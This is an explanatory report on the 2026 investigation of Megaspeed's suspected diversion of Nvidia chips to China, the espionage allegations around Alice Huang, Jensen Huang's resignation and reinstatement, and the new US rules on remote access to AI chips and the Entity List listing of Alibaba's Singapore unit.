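Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections. That doesn't directly contradict Jensen Huang, because a company might let in government agents and still refuse to open boxes for a supplier's staff. Megaspeed's director, Tan Yong Pong, said in November 2026 that the company took its obligations under US export control law "extremely seriously" and was ready to cooperate fully, Tatlow reported.

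Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could be much better evidence than a denial, but only if the lawyers start from the manufacturers' shipping records and find each machine. A census based on Megaspeed's own inventory would miss any server missing from that inventory.

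### Why inspections have trouble catching diversion

In theory, a fairly small inspection should detect diverted chips. The 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly bought would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. If someone had sent 400 of those servers to China, an inspector who asked to see 100 chosen at random from a complete list of serial numbers would have about a 91 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing servers.

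In practice, inspectors seldom have a complete list of machines. Nvidia's count left out 50,000 chips, enough to fill 6,250 servers, and inspectors don't look for machines that aren't listed. They also seldom choose machines at random. A host who knows they are coming can show them a hall of working servers and keep them away from the warehouse.

Servers still in their boxes are even harder to check. An inspector can log in to a running server and read its chips' serial numbers, but a sealed box has only a label, and the server inside may have had its GPUs removed. Megaspeed may have had good reasons for leaving equipment in boxes, since data centres often have to wait for electricity and cooling, but Nvidia's team could not verify a box's contents without opening it.

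An inspection also covers only one place at one time. If inspectors visit one site on Monday and another on Thursday, the owner can truck the same servers between them so that they are counted twice. The end-use check in June 2025 could not have covered the GB300 chips that arrived that November. That check probably took place in Singapore, since Singaporean officials took part, but most of the hardware in Megaspeed's known orders was for its Malaysian subsidiary. US agents have no police powers in either country and depend on the local government to let them in.

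Some diverted servers never reach the declared data centre because a middleman sends them elsewhere. Inspectors then have to notice that a delivery is missing, which is difficult if the equipment has changed hands several times.

Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would begin requiring overseas buyers to use software that tracks the location of its technology. Continuous tracking would solve the problem with one-off visits, as long as the machines are switched on and connected. It would be less useful for servers in boxes, and investigators would still have to decide whether a server that stopped sending its location had broken down or left the country.

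### Charges as of December 7, 2026

Nobody has been publicly charged over the suspected diversion through Megaspeed, although the American and Singaporean investigations remain open. In other chip-smuggling cases, the Department of Justice counts seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China.

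Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 6 that the Justice Department had "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). He described Megaspeed as the subject of the investigation and said Nvidia was not a target. But he said prosecutors would charge anyone at Nvidia, including its chief executive, if they found evidence of a crime, according to Ma's *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (2026). Nvidia has delayed filing its quarterly results while it investigates whether Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang led to any violation of US law.

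California is investigating Nvidia separately under state law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company on November 19 to find out whether advanced chips or confidential information had reached China and whether Nvidia had misled investors about the risk, according to *Nvidia hit with California subpoena over Jensen Huang scandal* (Mollman, 2026). Bonta could bring a case over misleading statements to investors even if federal prosecutors never show that Nvidia broke export rules.

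## November 2026: the espionage allegation and Jensen Huang's resignation and return

While prosecutors looked for diverted chips, US intelligence agencies had Alice Huang under electronic surveillance. On October 29, 2026, about three weeks before The Information reported the introductions, The New York Times began publishing what the agencies had reportedly found.

American officials had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset and was passing information to Beijing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026). An asset gives an intelligence agency information or help without being one of its officers. Officials already suspected her of helping China get restricted chips. The surveillance also revealed her close relationship with Jensen Huang, an influential ally of President Trump, which alarmed the White House.

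A second article, on November 6, identified the agency as China's Ministry of State Security. The ministry allegedly recruited her to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang, as part of an effort to learn more about American AI chips and possibly to get Nvidia to push for China to receive its most advanced chips. Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes that article at length. TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) adds that a memo to the same effect had circulated among Trump's senior policymakers the previous spring.

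The New York Times gave more detail in *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026). In December, it reported on other Megaspeed executives, according to Kurunç's *Megaspeed Executives Had Contact With China’s Spy Agency, NYT Says* (2026).

| New York Times article | What it added | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| October 29 | US officials had concluded that Alice Huang was an asset and was close to Jensen Huang | People briefed on the surveillance, other officials, industry executives and analysts |
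| November 6 | The ministry recruited her to gather intelligence on him and possibly influence Nvidia | People briefed on US surveillance |
| November 22 | She was in touch with a ministry officer from spring 2025 to autumn 2026, and Kang Wei worked with the same ministry | Multiple people with knowledge of US intelligence reports |
| December | Several other current and former Megaspeed executives had contact with the ministry | US intelligence |

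The newspaper does not report how many sources it had. Someone briefed on surveillance knows what analysts concluded from it, but may never have heard a recording or read a transcript. The sources asked for anonymity because the findings are classified. Some may have been unhappy that Trump knew of the findings and did nothing. That would give them a motive to talk, but it is not a reason to think they were lying.

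Nobody has published an intercepted message, the memo or the name of the ministry officer. The intelligence reportedly includes shipping records, but those concern the roles of Alice Huang and Kang Wei in a network of companies suspected of smuggling. On November 12, the Associated Press wrote in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises US security concerns* (2026) that it could not independently confirm the newspaper's reports.

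There is good reason to believe that US agencies reached this conclusion. Officials with direct knowledge of the briefings told The New York Times that advisers had raised it with Trump at least twice, and that he played it down both times. Trump has since questioned whether she was a spy, which is different from denying that his advisers told him she was. It is much harder to judge from outside whether the agencies were right.

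### Recruitment, influence and secrets

The scandal involves three separate claims: that the ministry recruited Alice Huang, that she influenced Nvidia's decisions, and that she passed on secrets. The reporting supports the first much better than the other two.

Even on the question of recruitment, the details made public mostly concern contact. A Chinese law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, and a businesswoman with access to thousands of Nvidia chips would interest the ministry whether or not she worked for it. The December report could mean that the ministry had several sources inside Megaspeed, or that officials routinely kept in touch with people in this business. The officials who call her an asset may have evidence that rules out the innocent explanation, but they have not released any.

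Surveillance can also record people exaggerating. If Alice Huang overstated her importance at Megaspeed, as Tim Teter reportedly said, she may have done the same when speaking to a ministry officer, though analysts are trained to allow for this.

The reported contacts continued for about a year after August 2025, when Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company. If she had left, her main value to the ministry would have been her relationship with Jensen Huang. If she was still running Megaspeed behind the scenes, as some at the company have suggested, she could also have told the ministry about its chips and customers.

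Singapore's police, who were not investigating espionage, had taken her passport and returned it in February 2026, according to the Associated Press. By then, US officials had told Trump about her. Either they had not shared their suspicions with Singapore's authorities, perhaps to protect the surveillance, or the authorities did not consider those suspicions a reason to keep her there.

The claim that she influenced Nvidia describes the ministry's aim, and none of the four articles is known to identify a decision that Nvidia made because of her. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who leads the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, told the New York Times that Jensen Huang was "someone you'd want to influence" because of his power, which explains why the ministry would try.

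Nvidia did lobby for looser limits on sales to China, and the US government approved sales of the H20 and then the H200 in the months after her reported contacts began. But Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to lobby and was doing so before the first reported contact. In January 2025, it publicly attacked the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. An Nvidia spokesman, John Rizzo, said that customers do not ask the company to press Washington on its China policy, and that Beijing had "strictly limited imports of our data center products", TechSpot reported. Such limits are relevant because a government that wanted Nvidia's best chips badly enough to recruit someone close to the company's chief executive might be expected to welcome the weaker ones. Still, China could have wanted the best chips for a few laboratories while protecting its own chipmakers from Nvidia's cheaper products.

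It is easier to believe that she influenced who got chips, as The Information has suggested. Megaspeed began its multibillion-dollar purchases in 2024, around the time someone photographed her with Jensen Huang in Taipei. If Nvidia favoured Megaspeed when chips were scarce, it could have been because of their personal relationship, whether or not a spy agency was behind it, or because Megaspeed had Alibaba's money.

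The newspaper's October article was more cautious about secrets than much of the later coverage. It reported that she was giving Beijing information, but left open whether she was learning anything about Nvidia. It also raised the possibility that Jensen Huang knew Trump's thinking on chip exports, which would be useful to Beijing before a summit. Nvidia replied that customers like Megaspeed receive "ordinary business information", not trade secrets or anything relevant to national security. That reply covers what the company gives its customers, but its chief executive could have told her something privately about the president's views.

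Jensen Huang told senators in December that he "never provided sensitive or confidential information" to Alice Huang and did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). His statement about what he believed is plausible because US officials never gave him a defensive briefing, the usual warning to someone whom a foreign agency may be targeting. Nvidia had said in October that it was confident the government would tell the company if it considered someone a threat to American industry. The government had considered Alice Huang such a threat for about a year without telling Nvidia.

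### The answers from Beijing, Megaspeed and Alice Huang

Beijing called the allegations "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. Governments almost always deny spying, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

Megaspeed told the New York Times in October that its "current leadership" took the matter extremely seriously, had hired outside lawyers and would cooperate with the US government, but it did not deny the allegations. The word "current" distanced the company somewhat from its former chief executive. In mid-November Megaspeed went further, saying that no verifiable evidence supported the allegations. But the company would not necessarily know whom its former chief executive met, particularly after she left.

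Alice Huang does not appear to have answered the allegation publicly. Neither she nor Kang Wei responded to the New York Times on November 22. Tatlow (2026) wrote in *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* that Newsweek could not reach her through Megaspeed or her WeChat account, and that her whereabouts were unknown. Her silence proves little, since anyone in her position would risk trouble with at least two governments by talking.

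### Nvidia's investigation and Jensen Huang's resignation

Nvidia first treated the story as a misunderstanding about an ordinary customer. In October, it called Jensen Huang's interactions with Alice Huang "not unusual or unexpected" and said he talks to thousands of customer executives a year.

That position lasted ten days. On November 8, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors, with outside lawyers, would investigate the reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive. The board wrote that it had "no reason to believe" that national security or Nvidia's secrets had been compromised, and that it had confidence in him. Because the investigation was just beginning, the statement reflected what the directors knew at the time and was not a finding.

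The same day, in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, Jensen Huang apologised to employees for being unfaithful to his wife, without naming anyone. He promised to cooperate fully with the investigation. Two days later, according to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

Jensen Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on November 12. Nvidia thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions" but gave no reason. The Associated Press linked the resignation to national security concerns about his relationship with Alice Huang. However, the New York Times had reported the day before that he had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. The timing suggests that the Times report was the immediate cause, since the board already knew of the spying allegation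 when it backed him four days earlier. Directors can also judge a relationship with a subordinate without access to classified intelligence.

Colette Kress, chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job. The board made Harvey Jones its first chair and began looking inside and outside the company for a permanent successor. Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent that day.

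### Why the board brought him back

On November 17, Jones told analysts on Nvidia's quarterly earnings call that the board did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back. Six days later, after Huang had been gone for 11 days, the board voted unanimously to bring him back.

Nvidia gave two main reasons. After several meetings with him, the directors were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". Input from senior levels of the US government had also made them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

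The word "candor" suggests that the directors had wondered whether he had been honest with them, which would make sense after the company's first account of the relationship. They said they were satisfied before he and Teter gave Congress conflicting accounts of when he learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

The government's assurance deserves some caution because it came from an administration whose president wanted Jensen Huang reinstated. Trump had called publicly for the reinstatement the day before the announcement and later said he had "convinced" the board, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. The New York Times reported that he saw Jensen Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the economy and the stock market. Trump also wrote that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of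 unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

None of this contradicts the intelligence findings. A spy can target someone who has broken no law and doesn't know he is a target, and he may pose little further risk once everyone knows who the spy is. The board's statement about Jensen Huang's return did not address whether China had recruited Alice Huang or what she had learned.

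Money was one reason for Jensen Huang's return, though the announcement referred to it only by calling the return good for stockholders. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply in his absence, and by the middle of the day he came back they were up about 34 per cent. The company had been worth about $4.5 trillion before the scandal, and the rise added around $1 trillion to its value. Many technology founders had also campaigned for him, and Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Yorkville Ives, said the board "knew it had no choice". Less than two weeks earlier, Ives had praised the directors for removing him.

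The investigation continues, and Jones stayed on as chair. Nvidia also created a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls, and began looking for its first chief compliance officer. The company had no such officer before, which gives some support to House committee leaders' complaint that it may have lacked basic compliance systems, though its lawyers had handled export rules.

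The US Securities and Exchange Commission has separately opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, Nolan reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Investors could have a claim even if no secrets were lost and no chips were exported illegally, because the claim would depend on what Nvidia told them about the risks.

### What Congress asked

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was pressing Nvidia about smuggling months before the espionage reports. In June 2026, she cited prosecutions involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips and $510 million of diverted servers, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She contrasted them with Jensen Huang's public claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and asked whether Nvidia's board was overseeing compliance properly. Huang declined to testify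 at a hearing on AI that month, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026).

The spying allegation made it much harder for Jensen Huang to decline questioning by Congress. On November 6, the Republicans John Moolenaar, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, who lead the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence, asked him to explain his dealings with Alice Huang in a closed-door briefing. They wrote that Congress had to determine how far the affair had put national security at risk. Newsweek reported that a first hearing was set for November 18, but he resigned on November 12. House lawmakers questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

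He testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that people had smuggled Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

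This was a limited reversal. Prosecutors had been bringing smuggling cases for months, so he could hardly have kept saying that there was no evidence. He also described the problem as one involving computers, which other companies often build around Nvidia's chips, and did not admit that Nvidia had known about any particular shipment.

Senators from both parties were hostile. Scott, a Republican, raised the possibility of a "cover-up", and Warren called the affair a "huge national security scandal". Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told Jensen Huang that spies influence their targets as well as gather information, and that Jensen Huang had been seeing Alice Huang while lobbying Congress. A promise that he never gave her anything confidential does not address the concern about influence. He may be unable to address it, because people whose views have shifted under someone else's influence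 might honestly believe they reached those views themselves.

According to McGuire's (2026) analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, senators also wanted to know how, and in what numbers, advanced chips may have reached China. Nvidia probably could not have given a reliable number, since it had earlier undercounted Megaspeed's purchases by 50,000 chips.

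### Where the report on the introductions fell

The Information had published its report on the introductions by November 18, six days after Jensen Huang resigned and five days before he returned. The report therefore did not contribute to his resignation, and there is no sign that it delayed his return. Nvidia did not mention Alibaba or the introductions when it announced his reinstatement.

Congress does not appear to have taken up the report in public either. Senators asked about Megaspeed, but no known account of the hearing includes a question about who introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang. House members may have raised it during their 11 hours in private with Jensen Huang. The subject did not suit the hearing well, because the introductions were probably legal and no source has connected him to them.

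If The Information's sources are right, Nvidia's sales team was already bringing Alice Huang a major customer in 2022, about three years before her first reported contact with the ministry. That could change the usual account of the espionage story, in which a Chinese agent worked her way into Nvidia. Intelligence agencies often recruit people for access they already have, and the ministry may have become interested in her because of a business that Nvidia had helped her start. However, US officials are still trying to establish how long she worked with Chinese intelligence, and may find that it began earlier.

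The board's investigation could reach back that far. Its announced subject is the foreign intelligence effort against Jensen Huang, but Trump described it as a review of Nvidia's compliance with export controls. A compliance review would give the lawyers more reason to look at early dealings with Alibaba. Jay Puri, who ran Nvidia's sales organisation at the time, would be an obvious person to interview.

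## November and December 2026: new US rules and the blacklisting of Alibaba's Singapore unit

On November 15, 2026, three days after Jensen Huang resigned, BIS announced its first general limits on renting American AI chips to Chinese companies from data centres abroad. Eight days later it put Megaspeed and Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, on the Entity List. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, because BIS had been asking the public about cloud access since 2023.

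BIS normally writes its own rules, but it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS gave no reason for the change. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had accused Nvidia of knowingly selling to China, while the head of BIS had been drawn into the dispute over Nvidia's emails to investigators, so the White House may have preferred that BIS not draft the rule.

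### Which data centres need a licence

The rule restricts shipments of chips in order to restrict renting. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a Chinese company. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule also covers customers that meet the same test for Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

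The rule also covers indirect access, so Alibaba could not avoid it by renting from a Singapore reseller that rents from the data centre. Exporters and data centres must check who owns and controls their customers. "Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in export law.

BIS attached the condition to the hardware to avoid having to claim that a login is an export. It had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that the new rule narrows the old position without entirely reversing it.

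Under the new rules, an American company could apparently still rent Alibaba a server that it buys and installs in Virginia, because the server never leaves the country. Members of Congress had complained about this kind of renting, and stopping it would probably take a law like the Remote Access Security Act.

For chips already abroad, the licence requirement depends on how the data centre uses them. If a data centre in Malaysia first serves local banks and later takes on a large Chinese customer, that change needs a licence even if the current owner had nothing to do with the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

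BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or posts to show people, because it did not consider them a comparable security threat. The exemption could matter a lot to Alibaba, which runs some of the world's largest online shops. Alibaba could use rented chips to recommend products without a licence, but would need one to train Qwen. The owner of the data centre may find it hard to tell which its customer is doing.

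### How much computing power is "significant"

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. If the chip can handle several number formats, the highest result counts.

An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. A GB300 chip has its highest TPP, 60,000, with 4-bit numbers, at 15,000 trillion operations a second. A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 758 H100s, or about 95 servers, without a licence. The limit for GB300s is 200 chips, which allows two racks but not three.

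At the prices Megaspeed paid, three GB300 racks cost just under $10 million, so the rule covers deals that are fairly small for this business. Every published Megaspeed order that matches a batch for Apex was far above the limit. The TPP figures here are calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

| Megaspeed order | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 816 H200 servers | 6,528 | 103 million | 8.6 |
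| 1,088 H100 servers | 8,704 | 138 million | 11.5 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | 17,984 | 285 million | 23.7 |
| 2,362 H100 servers | 18,896 | 299 million | 24.9 |
| 249 GB300 racks | 17,928 | 1,076 million | 89.6 |

A company that stayed below the limit could still train a model, but slowly. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take nearly 13 months to do 10²⁵ operations, about the scale of the largest training runs of 2023.

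BIS counts the chips in "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one, to stop companies from avoiding the limit by renting, for example, 750 chips from each of ten data centres. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so ten sites training one model would almost certainly be linked, but ten unconnected sites answering users' questions might not be. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the limit and the method of adding sites together.

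### The five countries and the deadlines

The second main part of the rule applies regardless of who the customers are. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Before November, a company in any of these countries could usually import the chips without a licence if its parent was not Chinese.

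Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia fairly easily, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian. The exemption does not cover the separate requirement for serving Chinese companies.

If this part had been in force in July 2025, someone would have had to apply to BIS before Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary could receive its $804 million of GB300 racks. BIS would have seen the order and could have asked who the racks were for.

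BIS also pressured these countries' governments, writing that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and that the consequences could include import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, as an "interim final rule", which applies immediately but can be revised by BIS after public comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Some shipments already on their way have until December 21 to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Data centres already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, to get a licence.

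BIS did not cancel existing contracts, but it wrote that data centres that want to continue must get the licence or "face future export restrictions". This reads more like a threat to cut off the supply of new chips than a ban on using the old ones. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014 would help companies contest those claims.

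### A Malaysian data centre with Apex as its tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company unconnected to Megaspeed owns 20 GB300 racks and has rented them all to Apex until 2028. The test is where Apex's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and that parent, Alibaba Group Holding, has its headquarters in Hangzhou. It doesn't matter that Apex is registered in Singapore or that Alibaba Group Holding is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The 20 racks have a combined TPP of 86.4 million, about seven times the limit.

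The Malaysian company can apply for a licence by February 17, but approval is very unlikely because its customer, Apex, has been on the Entity List since November 23. BIS would weigh the case on its merits if the customer were an ordinary Chinese software company.

It could reduce Apex's share to two racks, which is below the limit, and look for other tenants for the remaining 18. A Malaysian bank or a Japanese carmaker could rent them without a licence. Another Chinese company would need one unless it rented so little that the total stayed below the limit or used the racks only for recommendations.

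If the company did nothing, the installed racks would keep working, but it would soon need replacement parts as they broke down, and newer chips in a few years. It would need American permission for many of these, and BIS could put the company itself on the Entity List.

Whatever it chooses, the company still owes its bank for the racks, and it may have to return Apex's deposit. It is exposed because it borrowed against a single large customer. New tenants may also pay less, because other data centres in the region will be trying to replace their Chinese customers at the same time.

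### The Entity List decision of November 23

The Entity List notice names seven companies, most of them Megaspeed's own.

| Company | Country in the notice | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The main company |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's owner |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed customer |
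| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary that ordered most of the known hardware |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

"PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, so the third Malaysian entry may be the subsidiary behind Megaspeed's business in Indonesia.

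BIS listed the companies "because of the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses, according to the notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not say that any of them had diverted chips.

That wording is the weakest available. BIS regulations allow it to list a company that has been involved in activities against US interests, is involved in them now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. In each case BIS needs reasonable cause based on specific facts, but it does not have to publish them. After two years of investigating Megaspeed, BIS relied on the risk of future involvement. It may lack proof of diversion, or it may not want to reveal evidence while prosecutors are still working on a criminal case.

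A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments made the decision. Sellers now need a licence to supply the seven companies with anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. The listing took effect on November 23, the day BIS filed the notice, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), so the companies had no time to stock up.

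### What the listing does to Apex

*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) described Megaspeed's listing as barring it from US-made semiconductors. That is nearly accurate for Megaspeed, whose business depends on buying Nvidia hardware. Being listed restricts Apex less than the word "blacklist" suggests, because Apex rented its computing power and, as a company with a Chinese parent, had needed a licence since 2023 to buy the best chips.

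The licence requirement now extends to any item subject to the export rules, even ordinary ones that most companies can buy freely, such as American office computers and commercial software. Banks, landlords and suppliers often avoid listed companies altogether, even when a deal would be legal, because checking each deal is expensive and they could be punished for a mistake.

It is less clear whether Apex may still rent small amounts of computing power. If renting is not an export, as BIS used to advise, a data centre could perhaps still rent Apex two GB300 racks without a licence, though few data centres are likely to try.

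The listing also does not extend to Alibaba Group or its other subsidiaries, so Alibaba has lost only one subsidiary's access. Another Alibaba company could apply to rent the same racks and get a case-by-case review instead of a presumed refusal, though BIS would surely notice if that company had taken over Apex's contracts.

Apex's money may be at greater risk than its access to chips. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment and intellectual property to Apex as security, according to company records described in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). Bloomberg found that Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance on the same day and received Speedmatrix's shares as collateral, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed began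 importing Nvidia chips within a week, according to customs records.

If the borrower can't pay, Apex would need a US licence to take delivery of the servers held as collateral, and BIS would presume refusal. Taking the shares would only give Apex control of another listed company. It could try to have the servers sold, but a transfer within Malaysia now also needs a licence unless the buyer is American. The best customers may therefore be the US cloud companies that compete with Alibaba, and they would know that Apex had few other buyers.

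### Alibaba's reply and its legal options

The next day, an Alibaba spokesperson told Liang that the listing was "erroneous" because Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and that Alibaba would "seek all legal avenues" to protect its rights and reputation.

The denial could well be true, because Apex was a tenant, and a tenant that never has physical possession of the servers has little chance to divert them. But BIS did not make the accusation being denied. To prove the listing wrong by BIS's own standard, Alibaba would have to show that Apex posed no significant risk of future involvement, which is much harder to prove than a clean record. Alibaba also can't easily rebut the facts behind the decision without knowing them. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear which findings had led Commerce to list Apex, according to Stanciuc.

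The simplest legal option is to ask the same committee to remove Apex from the list. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so any one department could block the request. Alibaba might offer to end its dealings with Megaspeed or let US officials see its rental contracts.

A lawsuit would be difficult. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Alibaba could still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the US Constitution, but judges are reluctant to overrule the government on national security, and a foreign company has weaker constitutional protection than a US one.

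The outcome of Alibaba's separate case over the Pentagon's 1260H list therefore has little bearing on Apex. That list, named after a section of a 2021 defence law, identifies what the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Its main legal effect is to keep them out of Pentagon contracts, and it does not restrict chip sales. Companies can challenge their listing under the ordinary law on federal agencies, so a judge can examine whether the Pentagon had enough evidence. Even so, a federal judge rejected challenges from the Chinese drone maker DJI and the Chinese sensor maker Hesai in 2025.

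### Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab

On November 19, the day the new rule took effect, the New York Times published evidence of ties between China's military and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou that Alibaba founded in 2017 with the Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University. Alibaba called the suggestion of military links "groundless".

Alibaba's role as a co-founder of the institute is a real but loose connection. A large Chinese technology company has many ordinary reasons to found an institute with its home province and the local university, and the institute could have taken on military work later without asking Alibaba.

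The report could still affect how BIS applies the new rule. BIS justified the licence requirement by arguing that rented computing power could be used to train models for weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Officials reviewing an Alibaba company's application case by case will presumably ask about Zhejiang Lab. However, BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason for listing Apex and did not mention military research in the listing. The listing, which came only four days after the newspaper's report, therefore does not officially confirm it.

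### Effects so far

SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Companies therefore appear to be taking the rule seriously well before the February deadline. The total includes delayed deals, some of which may still go ahead once BIS starts issuing licences.

Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the US measures would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres in Southeast Asia (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). He expected Malaysia to be hit especially hard, and Thailand and Indonesia to be affected too. Three days before BIS announced the rule, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of powerful chips. Such a law could help Malaysian companies get licences, since BIS would have a local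 regulator to check with.

Chinese AI companies now have to decide which work to move, and SemiAnalysis expects that they may train models in China and run the finished models abroad. This makes technical sense because training a large model needs thousands of connected chips in one place, which the rule makes hard to rent. Answering users' questions needs far fewer chips for each copy of a model, so a company can spread the work over small, unconnected sites that each stay below the limit.

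Companies that train models in China need chips there. The US now considers licences for H200s, within limits on quantity, but Nvidia says Beijing has "strictly limited" imports of its data-centre products. Beijing was already wary of American concessions before the scandal. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Losing access to rented Nvidia chips abroad is a real setback for Beijing, but the government also wants its technology companies to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and the loss removes one of their main reasons to put off the switch.

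The November rule makes that switch harder in one respect. A Chinese company can design its own AI chip, as Alibaba does, but the most advanced factories are outside China, mainly in Taiwan. Foreign factories already had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has now left fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Chinese designers will have to rely more on factories in China, which are less advanced and have limited capacity.

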